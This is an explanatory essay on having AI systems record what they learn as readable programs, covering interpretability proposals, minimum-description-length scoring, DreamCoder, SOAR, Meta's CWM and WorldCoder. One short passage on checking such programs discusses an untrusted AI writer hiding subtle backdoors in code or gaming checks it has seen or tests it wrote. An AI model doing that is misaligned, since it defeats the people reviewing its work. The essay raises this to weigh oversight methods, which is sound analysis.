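# AI systems that write what they have learned as programs

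## The proposal that learned knowledge be written as programs

In machine learning, systems acquire abilities from data instead of following instructions that a person wrote. Most learning systems in use today are neural networks, which store what they have learned in weights. These are numbers that training adjusts until the network gives good answers. A toy network may have a few hundred weights, while a language model has many billions. Anyone with access can print the weights, but nobody can tell what the network has learned by reading them.

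Several researchers have proposed that learning systems keep their knowledge as programs in a language such as Python. These programs might describe how the world behaves, and might also describe the steps the system itself takes in a given situation. People could then read what the system had learned, correct a mistake in one place and test the rest.

Parts of the idea are old. Expert systems, which date from the 1970s, also stored knowledge as explicit rules, but engineers had to collect those rules from human specialists. Program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from examples, a description or a specification, did not need the specialists but had to search through an enormous number of possible programs. The prospects look different now because large language models, networks that learn from vast amounts of text, can write usable code.

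### Weights and programs as stores of knowledge

In a simple example, an agent is in a room of five squares in a row, numbered 0 to 4. A key lies on square 1, and a locked door stands at square 4. The agent can step left or right, take the key, or try to open the door. Knowing how the room works means being able to predict what each action will do. A transition function makes that prediction by taking a state and an action and returning the next state. The function for this room takes eleven lines of Python.

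```python
KEY_SQUARE, DOOR_SQUARE = 1, 4

def step(square, has_key, door_open, action):
    if action == "left" and square > 0:
        square = square - 1
    elif action == "right" and square < DOOR_SQUARE:
        square = square + 1
    elif action == "take" and square == KEY_SQUARE:
        has_key = True
    elif action == "open" and square == DOOR_SQUARE and has_key:
        door_open = True
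    return square, has_key, door_open
```

Each branch covers one action and the conditions under which it works, and an action whose conditions fail changes nothing. A reader can see from the names what the parts stand for. The rules can also be changed separately. If a programmer deletes `and has_key`, the door no longer needs a key to open, but walking and picking up the key work as before. The function also covers situations that nobody has tried. Five squares, with the key taken or not and the door open or not, make 20 states. With four actions, there are 80 cases, all of which a computer can run through in an instant.

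A neural network can hold the same knowledge. Suppose that it receives the situation as eleven numbers, each 0 or 1: five mark the agent's square, two the key and the door, and four the chosen action. Sixteen internal units each multiply the eleven numbers by weights of their own, add up the products and a constant, and pass on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. Seven output units then combine those sixteen results to predict the next state. With *x* for the input and *y* for the prediction, the whole computation is

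*h* = max(0, *W*₁*x* + *b*₁),  *y* = *W*₂*h* + *b*₂

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ contain the weights and *b*₁ and *b*₂ the constants, 311 numbers in all. Training starts from random values. The network predicts the outcome of a recorded move, and the training algorithm measures the error, works out for each of the 311 numbers which small change would reduce it, and makes those changes. After some thousands of rounds the predictions come out right.

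This procedure does not reserve a particular weight for the key. A person could build the door rule into a single unit, with weights of 1 from "agent on square 4", "has the key" and "action is open", weights of 0 from everything else and a constant of −2. That unit would give 1 when all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Training seldom produces a unit like this. Usually several units together represent a condition, and each also contributes to predictions about other things.

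In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) examined networks that play Breakout, an arcade game in which a paddle keeps a ball in the air. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, had written one of these networks number by number from a plan of how to play. That network uses 4% of its available weights, with a median size of 10 and a maximum of 1,000. A network produced by ordinary training uses nearly all of its weights, with a median size of 0.08 and none as large as 9. Since both are networks, weights are hard to read less because of their format than because of how training sets their values.

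Trained weights have structure too. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied a network that translates short commands into actions and had been trained on the command "jump" only on its own, never in combinations. They had a language model inspect the network and write a program to modify it. The program changed 257 weights, mainly by moving the network's internal representation of "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", and accuracy on the new combinations rose from 0% to 99.8%. So the network had already learned how to combine commands, in a form that a small, targeted change could extend to "jump".

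Moving such knowledge to another network is harder. In image-recognition networks, Li and colleagues found that copying the numerical changes from one network into another, separately trained for the same job, gave a negligible gain. When they instead reran the editing programs on the second network, so that each program measured that network before changing it, the programs kept 83 to 110% of their original benefit on average. What a weight means depends on the other weights in its network, whereas the line about the key would work in any program that uses the same names.

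In *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus (2026) makes this kind of comparison using thirteen properties that a store of knowledge may have. He judges that the weights of language models fully possess three: they persist, they copy without loss and they can express most of what people know. He finds that they lack precision, inspectability and any record of where a piece of knowledge came from, and that they cannot carry out what they describe. They partly possess the other six, including the ability to accept a correction. The judgment that weights cannot carry out what they describe fits a language model that produces text for someone else to act on, but it would not fit the Breakout network, which moves the paddle by itself. Monperrus credits code with all thirteen properties, but he notes that goals and values are not computations, so code can record them only as comments, which no machine checks.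 He adds that a person may be able to read every line of a climate model without being able to follow the billions of steps it takes when it runs.

### Four versions, 2019 to 2024

Juliano's *Position Paper* (2019) made the first and most demanding version of the proposal. It called for "transparent machine learning", in which source code represents both the model (whatever the system has learned) and the learner (the procedure that does the learning). The system would search among possible programs and end with an ordinary executable one. Its developers could include the learner in that program, so that it went on updating itself, or leave it out for safety and stability. In the example of the room with the key, a program that included the learner would contain both `step` and the code that rewrites `step` after a wrong prediction, so the system's learning procedure would be written in the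 same form as its knowledge of the world.

Juliano ranks legibility above every other aim, including efficiency. An engineer of reasonable skill must be able to understand and change the code, because "incomprehensible source code is just another type of opaque model". He expects the first attempts to fail this test, and prints a sample of what they might produce, with random strings of characters as function names and inputs called `_0`, `_1` and `_2`. He calls this the labelling problem, and includes in it the need for algorithms and data structures that programmers recognise and comments that explain the program's purpose. A full solution, he thinks, may have to wait for general AI. In the meantime, the search would have to select for legibility from the beginning, since a search that rewards only short or accurate programs may settle on one that nobody can follow. Once people had understood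 the readable version, the system would translate it into a faster one and supply a proof that the two are equivalent, simple enough for a small program to check.

Juliano is not very worried about the size of the programs, because teams already divide up the reading of software too large for one person to understand. He is more worried about tasks such as face recognition. For these he allows the program to keep a separate store of data, such as a large table of facial measurements, which analysts could study but could not read as rules. This is a large concession, because if most of what a face recogniser has learned goes into the table, that knowledge may stay as obscure as before, even if the surrounding code is clear. Juliano asks that the data portion be as small as possible, but he had no working system to test how small it could be.

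In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed a different division of labour, in which neural networks would do the learning and AI would then rewrite the results as conventional software. They argue that this software could work just as well as the network. To guarantee safety, they proposed that powerful AI systems should run only as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification. They described two strategies for turning a network into code.

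The first of these is the introspective route, in which a system writes out the knowledge in its own weights as code. Humans already do something similar. A physicist's brain is as opaque to her as a network is to its engineers, yet she can state how objects fall in a form that others can turn into a program. Tegmark and Omohundro caution that humans are the only species that does this fairly well, so a machine might need intelligence of at least human breadth before it could convert all of its own knowledge. In that case, the method would become available only after the systems it was meant to make safe had arrived.

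Their other strategy is the extraction route, in which a separate AI with full access to a trained network analyses it and writes an equivalent program. This depends on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted researchers in that field to go beyond diagnosing whether a network is trustworthy and replace the network with verified code.

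In the room with the key, extraction means recovering `step` from the 311 numbers. Introspection needs a learner that can write, such as a language model that has practised in the room and is then asked for the rules. Even if its answer were correct, we could not tell from the program whether the model had drawn on whatever guided its own moves or had composed a plausible account from the many mentions of keys and doors in its training text.

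Skalse (2023), in *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, drops the requirement that the program match the network. He points out that a reader can check a proof without trusting the mathematician who found it, but someone who cannot judge a chess move has to trust the player. He proposes having the untrusted network write a program that chooses the moves, so that people can examine the program once instead of judging each move. His main example is medical advice. Developers can train a language model not to recommend homeopathy and test it at length, but they cannot try every input. If the model instead wrote a system of explicit medical rules, they might be able to establish that no input leads to that recommendation. The rule system's internal structure could be completely different from the network's, as long as it did the job and people could understand it.

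One reader objected beneath the post that writing an interpretable program with general intelligence would itself take general intelligence, and that intelligence may be too messy to interpret. Skalse agreed with the first point, and said that his plan still involves building the powerful network but removes the need to trust it. To the second, he replied that if no interpretable program can do a given job, then mechanistic interpretability must also fail on networks that do it. This reply shows that the two approaches share a limit when the goal is a complete explanation, but not how hard such a program would be to find. An analyst might also learn enough about a network to rule out one danger without being able to write a program that replaces it.

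Another reader doubted that a large set of special-case rules could handle tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, which have many exceptions. Skalse thought the main problem with older rule-based systems was the labour needed to build them. IBM's question-answering system Watson took a large team four years, and many language models working together might put a thousand years of work into such a project over a weekend. However, he agreed with a third reader that in some fields competitive programs would have to contain opaque parts. A chess program might combine a search procedure in plain code with a network that evaluates positions, and language models could write a thousand small functions to detect features of the position, leaving the network less to do.

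*Constructability* (Segerie and Gédéon, 2024) proposes much the same kind of artefact but focuses more on how to build and maintain it. Software teams change shared code through pull requests, which are proposed edits that colleagues review before they take effect. Segerie and Gédéon would develop AI systems the same way. Language models would propose each new feature or correction, and automatic tests, simulations, other language models and people would examine it. Every change would leave a record, so that an engineer who found a bad rule could trace when and why it was added. Unlike the version of Juliano's scheme that includes the learner, the finished system would not keep learning in use, because it would then no longer be the program that the reviewers approved.

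Segerie and Gédéon cite Stockfish, a chess engine that used no deep learning before 2020, as evidence that plain code can improve without getting longer. Between its first and tenth versions, its rating rose from 2748 to 3528 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, while the code stayed at about 14,000 lines. Chess is a favourable case because it has exact rules and every proposed change can be scored automatically. Segerie and Gédéon acknowledge that no one has matched deep learning in plain code at Go or at recognising photographs. In their view, the plan depends chiefly on whether general, human-like performance requires densely connected networks or could also come from separate, explainable modules.

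The two researchers built a small prototype to recognise one class of flower photographs. They defined a hierarchy in which a flower head consists of petals and a disk and stands beside leaves and a stem, then trained a tiny network on each part and combined the answers. The combined system was right 76% of the time on a set in which half the pictures showed the flower, compared with 92% for a single small network trained in the usual way. They could replace the petal detector with another one, trained separately on slightly different data, without a noticeable loss of accuracy, which the copied edits of Li and colleagues did not achieve. Giving each part a defined job evidently helps. However, each detector was still a network, and the researchers sorted the training images by hand after finding language models too unreliable for the task. The prototype therefore tests whether recognition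 can be divided into parts, but provides little evidence about whether plain code can do the recognising.

### Writing programs directly from experience

In a third route, a learner acts, observes what happens and writes a program that accounts for the observations, so no one has to convert the contents of a finished network. Juliano's search over programs takes this route. In the room with the key, an agent might try the door and see nothing happen, then pick up the key, try again and see the door open. It would then write a rule that makes opening the door depend on the key, and revise the rule if a later observation contradicted it.

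Monperrus calls this "learning by execution" and describes it as a cycle. The agent runs a probe, which is a short program for finding out something about the world, reads the output, and records what it has found in code that it keeps. Later runs and tests show whether the finding still holds, and a failure starts the cycle again. Monperrus considers WorldCoder the closest existing system. It uses its own interactions with a game-like environment to write a Python program that models the environment's transitions and rewards, then plans with that program. Such a program is an executable world model, meaning a runnable program, written by a learning system, that predicts how an environment will respond to actions.

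The agents that take this approach today are language models, which already have a great deal of knowledge in their weights. Monperrus examined eight months of logs from coding agents he had used. He counted an edit as learned by execution if it contained a distinctive number or name that had first appeared in the output of a program run in the same session. By this measure, 11.6% of edits were learned by execution, and they made up 27.9% of the edited lines. He attributed 57% of edits to what the agent already had, from its weights or from reading by other means, and the rest to existing files. The logs come from one researcher's projects, and the measure misses lessons that add no distinctive number or name to an edit, so the proportions may differ a good deal elsewhere. Still, they suggest that a program written "from experience" will often combine a few observed facts with a structure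 that the model supplied from memory.

### Five premises

The case for keeping learned knowledge as programs depends on five claims.

1. Learners can find programs that fit their experience.
2. Knowledge already in weights, including knowledge about the system itself, can be turned into programs.
3. People can read the result.
4. The program performs nearly as well as a network.
5. People can check the program without trusting whatever wrote it.

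Not every version of the proposal needs every premise. A learner that writes code directly from experience does not need premise 2, and neither does Skalse's plan, but the introspective and extraction routes cannot work without it. An engineer who only wants a faster robot may not care about premise 3. As a route to safe AI, the proposal needs the last three premises to hold at once for the same program, which is a much stronger requirement than each holding separately.

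Fitting experience has to mean more than reproducing it. A program that lists every recorded move with its outcome fits the record perfectly but predicts nothing new. If the agent in the room always happened to take the key before it went to the door, the eleven lines above would fit its records, but so would a version without `and has_key`, because the agent never tried the door without the key. For premise 1 to be true, a learner must find programs that also predict moves it has not recorded, and must know or discover which moves to try, all in a reasonable time. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a network's training algorithm can calculate which way to adjust every weight, while a search through programs has no such calculation to guide it and faces a number of candidates that grows exponentially with their length.

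Premise 2 raises the question of when a program holds the same knowledge as a network. The easier standard is that the two behave the same way. *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a student project at Stanford University, applies this standard by training a model to write programs and rewarding it for the share of held-out test cases on which a program's output matches the target's. But two systems can agree on every test case while working differently, and they may then disagree on other cases. The harder standard is faithfulness, which requires the program to match the mechanism that produces the network's behaviour. A faithful program should make the same errors as the network, and altering the part of the network that corresponds to a rule should change the behaviour as the rule implies.

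Some recent results appear to meet the easier standard. Goworek and colleagues gave two language models the weights of the Breakout network that Astra had written and asked for equivalent Python, without letting them run the network. Both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But the network had begun as a plan in a model's reply, so the two models were recovering a program already written into it. When the researchers trained networks on three games of their own design, Astra could mostly tell from the weights where things were on the board but not how the game worked. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) likewise describes one model's unaided reading of weights as "local arithmetic plus priors", meaning small calculations plus guesses from general knowledge.

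The same premise covers a system's knowledge about itself, which is harder to determine. An agent in the room might report that it walks to square 1 and takes the key if it doesn't have it, and otherwise walks right and opens the door. An observer can check this account against the agent's moves, but the premise also requires that the account come from, or at least agree with, the process that selects those moves. An agent that wrote its account after watching recordings of itself could pass the observer's check and still be wrong about why it moves as it does.

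A program is legible if a competent reader can tell what each part stands for and predict what the whole will do. The ability to predict can be tested by giving readers the code and a new situation and checking whether they forecast the output. Writing a program in Python doesn't guarantee that it is legible. If the names in `step` are replaced with `_0`, `_1` and `_2`, it behaves exactly as before, but a reader has to work out from the arithmetic that one of the inputs is a key. Premise 3 also needs to specify the size of the program. Juliano supposed that enough people could together understand a model of hundreds of billions of lines, but he granted that they might finish too late for it to matter.

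In the example of the room with the key, the program loses no performance because its eleven lines capture everything about the room. Premise 4 is interesting only if it holds where nobody can state the rules in advance, and its advocates need to put a figure on "nearly" before they see the results. Skalse would accept some loss of performance in return for transparency, provided it is not too large, but doesn't specify an amount. The gap between 76% and 92% in the flower prototype might be tolerable in a gardening guide but would be intolerable in a medical scanner. If a mixed system matches a network only because its program calls on one for the difficult part, whoever reports the score should also report how much the network contributes to it.

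Skalse's analogy with proof depends on the last premise, which holds in a small enough world. Anyone can run `step` on all 80 cases and compare the answers with the room, whether or not they trust its author. Larger programs have too many cases for that. Replay verification, which runs recorded actions through a program and checks that it reproduces the recorded observations, covers only what has already happened. A proof can cover every input, but it shows only that the program meets a specification, which someone trustworthy has to write. Ordinary code review falls between the two, and a commenter on Segerie and Gédéon's proposal brought up the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Skalse himself conceded that the network must at least write its programs without backdoors too subtle for the reviewers, so the check still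 requires a little trust in the writer. Premise 5 therefore has to specify what kind of writer the check must work against. A check that catches honest mistakes may be worthless against a capable writer who has seen it, especially if that writer also supplied the tests.

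## How a learner finds a program that fits its data

Program synthesis treats learning as a search through the programs a language allows for the one that scores best against the data. The score must reward more than accuracy, because otherwise a list of every recorded move would score as well as the actual rules of the room with the key.

### Scoring a program against the data

The standard score is the sum of two logarithms:

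log P(data | program) + log P(program)

A learner can score a program by adding two logarithms. The first is the logarithm of the probability that the program gives the data, which measures fit. It is 0 if the program predicts every observation with certainty, and negative if the program makes some observations improbable. The second is the logarithm of the program's prior probability, which is its probability before the learner sees any data. Designers usually choose a prior that makes short programs more probable than long ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a program given the data is proportional to the product of these two probabilities, so the program with the highest score is also the most probable one.

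The score can also be read as a length. In an efficient code, a message with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, which keeps common messages short. If we use logarithms to base 2 and reverse the sign, the score becomes the number of bits needed to write down the program plus the number needed to write down the data using the program. The principle of minimum description length is to choose the program with the smallest total. *Learning Efficient Disambiguation* gives the short derivation and stresses that the lengths must come from an optimal code. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) also equates the shortest total with the most probable hypothesis.

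In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald uses strings of 10,000 binary digits to show how regularity in data allows a shorter program. If the string is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, a one-line loop prints it. If the digits come from tossing a coin, the shortest program almost certainly has to contain the whole string, because there is no regularity to exploit.

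The same accounting works for the room. Suppose the agent has recorded sixteen different moves. Specifying one of the 80 cases and one of the 20 possible next states takes a little under 11 bits, which we round down to 10 bits per move. In three of the moves, the agent tried to take the key on squares 0, 2 and 3, where there is no key, and nothing happened. The table below compares three candidate programs in a small language made for such rooms. The lengths of the two sets of rules are invented.

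| Program | Bits for the program | Bits for the data, given the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lookup table of all sixteen moves | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| The exact rules | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Rules that let the agent take the key on any square | 40 | 30 (three exceptions at 10 bits each) | 70 |

The exact rules take the fewest bits. They take 10 fewer than the looser rules, which makes them 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable. They take 100 fewer than the lookup table, and this gap grows as the learner sees more moves. After forty different moves, the table would take 400 bits, while the exact rules would still take 60.

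With less evidence, the result can be wrong. If the agent had tried only one of the squares without a key, the looser rules, with the failed attempt listed as a one-off exception, would total 50 bits and get the best score. The door rule can go wrong in the same way. Until the agent tries the door without the key, the version without `and has_key` scores higher because it is shorter. So the agent still needs to choose informative moves, even when its program scores well.

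The ranking also depends on the language. The exact rules could take 60 bits only if the language already had building blocks for things like squares and objects. As plain Python text, at eight bits per character, `step` takes more than 3,000 bits. The lookup table would get longer too, but not in the same proportion, so the order could change. Grünwald explains that switching between two general-purpose languages changes the length of the shortest program by no more than a constant, however long the data are. That constant matters little for very long records, but it may decide the ranking for a short one. He also reports that no program can find the shortest program for every possible set of data. Practical methods therefore use more restricted languages and will miss some regularities.

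### The size of the search

A learner that can score programs must still find the one with the highest score. If the language offers *b* choices at each step, there are *bⁿ* programs of *n* steps. With 20 building blocks, that makes 8,000 programs of three steps, 3.2 million of five and about 10 trillion of ten. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of possibilities, so the 60-bit rules for the room are one of about 10¹⁸ strings of that length. The paper on DreamCoder, a system described below, reports a plain enumeration that tried up to 400 million programs in 24 hours. At that speed, searching every 60-bit string would take nearly eight million years.

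A learner can shorten its search by discarding candidates early. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a "bottom-up" search that starts with the smallest expressions and combines them into larger ones. After each round, it runs all the expressions on the example inputs. If several give the same outputs, it keeps only one. For instance, sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once, so the search drops the double sort without any built-in rules about sorting. It then never builds the larger programs that would have contained the double sort.

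The shortcut treats two expressions as the same if they agree on the examples, even if they differ elsewhere, so it can't distinguish "the first element" from "zero" when every example list starts with 0. The shortcut also fails when an expression's value depends on its surroundings, as in a function that calls itself, unless the user supplies extra examples. Even with aggressive pruning, Solar-Lezama finds it hard to get beyond "a handful of terms", and the method is especially bad at finding numerical constants.

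Another remedy is to solve the problem in pieces. One of his examples asks for a program that turns the pair (4, 5) into 4, (12, 14) into 12, (13, 10) into 10 and (5, 1) into 1. The program "return the first number" handles the first two pairs, and "return the second number" handles the other two. The learner then only has to find a condition that separates the two groups, such as "the first number is smaller than the second". Each of these searches is much smaller than a search for the whole program. However, a person still has to provide a language in which the pieces are short.

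### DreamCoder and learned libraries

DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021) builds much of the language it writes programs in. The difficulty of searching for a program is roughly the number of plausible choices at each step (the breadth) raised to the power of the program's size (the depth). DreamCoder reduces the depth by adding useful functions to a library, so that later programs need fewer steps. The larger library increases the breadth, and a neural network reduces it again by predicting which functions a task is likely to need.

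The system starts with a basic language and a set of related tasks, usually 100 to 200, each defined by a few examples. It then repeats a cycle of three phases.

1. *Solving tasks.* DreamCoder takes a batch of tasks and tries programs on each one, in the order of probability that the network assigns. It keeps up to five working programs per task, choosing those with the best combination of fit and prior probability.
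2. *Compressing the solutions.* It looks for code that several solutions share, and adds a shared piece to the library as a new function if this shortens the library and the solutions taken together.
3. *Training the network.* The network practises predicting the solution from the task. Half of its practice tasks are ones that DreamCoder has already solved. The system invents the other half by assembling random programs from the library and running them to see what they produce.

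The first two phases use the score from the previous section with one more term, for the library. In the version that Ellis and colleagues published in 2020, the aim is approximately to maximise

log P(library) + Σ [log P(task | program) + log P(program | library)]

where the sum runs over all the tasks, with one program for each. Suppose that five solutions contain the same 30-bit fragment. Written out each time, it costs 150 bits. If the library holds it once, and each solution calls it by a 5-bit name, the cost falls to 55 bits. A fragment that occurs in only one solution would make the total longer, so it stays out.

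Shared code is often hard to see. In one example, DreamCoder had written a program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number. Each program worked through the list by calling itself, and the two had few meaningful pieces in common. But both applied a function to every element, an operation programmers call `map`. To find this shared operation, DreamCoder had to rewrite the programs in equivalent forms, and there were about 10¹⁴ ways to do so. Ellis and colleagues devised a data structure that represents all of these rewrites in a graph of about a million nodes, which a computer can build in minutes.

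The network must be fast as well as accurate, because DreamCoder tries so many programs. It therefore runs once per task, and gives the probability of each library function appearing as each argument of each other function. This is enough to teach it to avoid some pointless variations. In one test with addition, a simpler network, trained more conventionally, added zero in 37% of the programs it suggested. DreamCoder's network did so in only 2.5%, and it also settled on a single way of grouping long sums.

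The best-known result comes from a set of 218 list-processing problems, with half reserved for testing. DreamCoder built about 20 new functions, many of them on top of earlier ones. It learned to filter a list, then used the filter to find the largest element, and that function to find the *n*th largest. After six cycles it could sort a list by taking the largest element, then the second largest, and so on. That program has five function calls, and the search found it in less than ten minutes. The same program has 32 calls when written in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

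The starting language already included `map`, a test for prime numbers and other useful functions, so DreamCoder did not learn list processing from nothing. Some of the problems were also easy. For the 2021 version, Ellis and colleagues removed 31 test problems that plain enumeration could solve within ten minutes. The sorting result shows how much a library can help when a task is slightly harder than those already solved. To learn this way, DreamCoder needs a training set with some problems that are easy enough to solve at the start and whose solutions help with the harder ones.

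Text editing gives a clearer comparison of the system before and after learning. In these tasks, the system might be shown that "Alan Turing" becomes "A.T." and have to find a program that also turns "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.". *DreamCoder* (2020) reports that the system solved 3.7% of 108 competition problems before training and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes per problem. The competition's winner had solved 82.4% with an hour and eight processors per problem, and DreamCoder solved 84.3% under those conditions. The competition also supplied a separate hand-made set of functions for each problem, whereas DreamCoder used one learned library for all of them.

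In drawing pictures and planning towers of blocks, DreamCoder solved nearly all the test tasks, but it never solved more than 60% with either its library or its network removed. Across the different kinds of task, runs that built deeper libraries tended to solve more problems (a correlation of 0.79), although this alone does not prove that the depth caused the success.

In another experiment, DreamCoder received numerical data generated by 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It started with arithmetic and list functions, but no built-in concept of a vector or a force. It first built vector operations, then a general inverse-square pattern that it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. Its best run found 93% of the laws and identities, and the average over five runs was 84%. Unlike real measurements, the data contained no errors or irrelevant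 quantities, so the task was closer to recovering known laws than to doing physics research.

A system can learn from a more limited starting language, but this takes a lot of computing time. Given only about a dozen basic operations from a 1959 version of the language Lisp, plus a way for functions to call themselves, DreamCoder solved all 20 introductory programming exercises and rebuilt much of the standard toolkit of functional programming. This took five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time. *DreamCoder* concludes that starting with rich built-in knowledge is better than learning so much from so little.

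### Language models as program writers

A language model has that built-in knowledge because it was trained on a great deal of code. It can therefore write a whole Python program in one go, without a specially designed language or a search that assembles programs piece by piece. In terms of the score, it supplies both a prior over programs and a guess about which ones suit the task. A computer can run the program on the examples and send any wrong outputs back to the model, which then tries to fix the program.

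Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, tested how well language models can write programs that solve puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which coloured grids change according to an unstated rule. Each puzzle shows two to ten grids before and after the change, and the solver must work out how a new grid changes. Claude-4-Sonnet solved 20.75% of the 400 test puzzles by writing a single program for each, and GPT-4.1 solved 8%. Much smaller open models, whose weights anyone can download and train further, solved 1 to 2.5%.

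The SOAR system gives an open model many more attempts and then trains it on the results. For each puzzle, the model writes 3,000 programs independently. It then makes 3,000 repairs, each time seeing what the program produced and what it should have produced. For these repairs, SOAR mostly chooses programs that already get many of the examples right, but sometimes tries less promising ones. It then holds a vote among all 6,000 programs' answers for the new grid, giving more weight to more accurate programs, and submits the two grids with the most support.

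After this search, SOAR fine-tunes the model, which means it continues the model's training on a small, chosen set of data. This set includes the successful programs and repairs. Because the model fails on most puzzles, SOAR also relabels its failed programs as correct solutions to different puzzles. For example, a program that rotated a grid instead of reflecting it is a correct solution to a puzzle in which grids rotate. SOAR runs the failed program on the original input grids, replaces the expected outputs with the program's actual outputs, and adds the new puzzle and its solution to the training data.

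Relabelling helped a little, depending on which programs were chosen. With a model of 14 billion weights, Pourcel and colleagues measured the share of training puzzles solved by 3,000 independent programs. It was 29.3% without fine-tuning and 34.7% after fine-tuning on correct programs only. Relabelling a random selection of programs gave 32.4%, less than with correct programs alone. The best result, 36.5%, came from relabelling a mixture of the most and least accurate programs for each puzzle. Training on repairs had a larger effect, raising the share solved by the full search from 34.8% to 42.9%.

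SOAR went through four rounds of search and training on 400 practice puzzles, then two more on the test puzzles, where it could use the example pairs but not the answers. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved by three of the five models.

| Model (billions of weights) | One program | 6,000 programs | 3,000 programs and 3,000 repairs | The same search after SOAR's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
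| Qwen-2.5-Coder (7) | 1.0 | 5.6 | 14.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder (32) | 1.5 | 12.9 | 25.3 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-Large-2 (123) | 2.5 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 45.5 |

Pooling the programs of all five models raised the result to 52%. At least one program produced the right grid in 57.25% of the puzzles, so voting sometimes discarded a correct answer. Some programs reproduced every example but failed on the new grid, which is again the problem of overly loose rules. SOAR also relies less on brevity than DreamCoder does. It weights votes by accuracy alone and favors short programs only when selecting some of its training data.

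The smaller models improved partly by training on programs that other models wrote. The 7-billion-weight model solved 19.9% of the test puzzles after training on its own programs, but 33% after training on programs from all five models and all the rounds. The comparison with Claude and GPT is uneven, since those models had one attempt per puzzle and SOAR had 6,000. Pourcel and colleagues tested SOAR only on ARC, so it is unclear how well it would work where examples are noisy or a program takes a long time to run.

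SOAR and DreamCoder improve in similar ways but store the improvement in different places. Fine-tuning SOAR's model raises the probability it gives to successful programs, so those programs take fewer bits to encode under the model, much as a library makes programs shorter in DreamCoder's language. However, DreamCoder's library is itself a program, while SOAR stores what it has learned about solving puzzles in the model's weights, so we can inspect its answer to each puzzle but not its skill in finding answers.

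Developers can also train a model by reinforcement learning. The model tries a task, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high one. *CWM* (2025), a paper from Meta, describes training a language model with 32 billion weights this way. On programming contest problems, the model receives 1 if its program passes every hidden test within the time and memory limits, and −1 otherwise. It makes eight attempts at each problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Unlike relabelling, this method can use a failed program without finding a task that the program solves.

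If all eight attempts fail under an all-or-nothing reward, the model learns nothing about which was closest. The team therefore added a middle grade for repairs to real software. A repair that fails the tests but closely resembles the known correct one receives 0 instead of −1. For hard problems that the model had never solved, the team at first put the hidden test in the model's instructions, which raised the success rate from zero to about 30%, and later removed it.

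The team also combined reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. It collected good solutions from a model trained by reinforcement learning, fine-tuned an earlier version of the model on them, and repeated the process. Over three rounds, the fine-tuned model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, rose from 30% to 37% and then 43%. Much of the model's early difficulty was in using its tools in the required format, so the gains reflect better tool use as well as better programming.

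### A network that predicts what code does

Meta's Code World Model is a neural network whose "world" is the computer that runs the code. Given `step`, the program for the room with the key, and a starting situation, it predicts which lines will run and how the variables will change. Its name makes it easy to confuse with a learner that writes an executable world model such as `step`, but what the Code World Model has learned about Python is in its weights.

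To teach it this, the team ran more than 120 million Python functions, recorded the values of their variables at each line, and trained the network to predict these records from the source code. For instance, if the agent is on square 4 without the key and the action is "open", the network should predict that the function skips the line that opens the door and returns the situation unchanged.

On CruxEval, a test that asks what short functions will return, *CWM* reports 87.7% correct answers when the model predicts the run line by line, and 94.3% when it reasons in ordinary language, which takes more than twice as much text. Python would give the right answer every time, so the ability is useful mainly when running the code is impractical, or if it also helps the model write better programs. *CWM* shows early examples in which the model first predicts how a function that has not been written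 yet would run, and then assembles the function from the predicted lines.

An experiment with smaller networks of 8 billion weights gives less support for the hope that learning to predict what code does makes a network better at writing it. Adding the recorded runs to the training data raised the score for predicting outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the success rate on SWE-bench Verified barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%. Also adding records of AI agents exploring, editing and testing real software raised that rate to 22.1%.

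## Programs that predict how an environment behaves

DreamCoder and SOAR learned from examples that people had prepared, but an agent in an environment has to collect its own. Each action adds a record of the state before it, the action, the state after it and any reward. The agent uses these records to write a transition function. It then plans by running possible action sequences through this function and choosing the one with the best predicted outcome.

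A language model could also read a description of the state and predict what comes next itself. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) contrasts this with having the model write code, which gives the same answer every time and which people can rerun and test without the model.

Agents wrote world models before language models could help them. One such agent, EMPA, learned many video games about as quickly as people do, according to *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025). However, EMPA wrote its rules in a domain-specific language that could only describe collisions between objects, so it could not learn games that worked in other ways.

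### WorldCoder's cycle of writing, testing and repairing

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) replaced the special language with Python and used GPT-4 to write the programs. The agent receives each state as a list of objects. Each object has a name and a position, and some have further fields, such as whether a door is open or locked. The agent sees the whole state, and the same action in the same state always has the same result.

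GPT-4 writes two functions. The transition function *T* predicts the next state. The reward function *R* takes a goal in English, such as "open the door", and returns the reward for a move and whether the goal has been reached. When the goal changes, only *R* has to change. The agent works in a cycle:

1. It takes at least ten actions and records what happens.
2. GPT-4 sees a random selection of the records and writes a program.
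3. The agent runs the program on every record. If any prediction is wrong, GPT-4 sees some of the failures and repairs the code.
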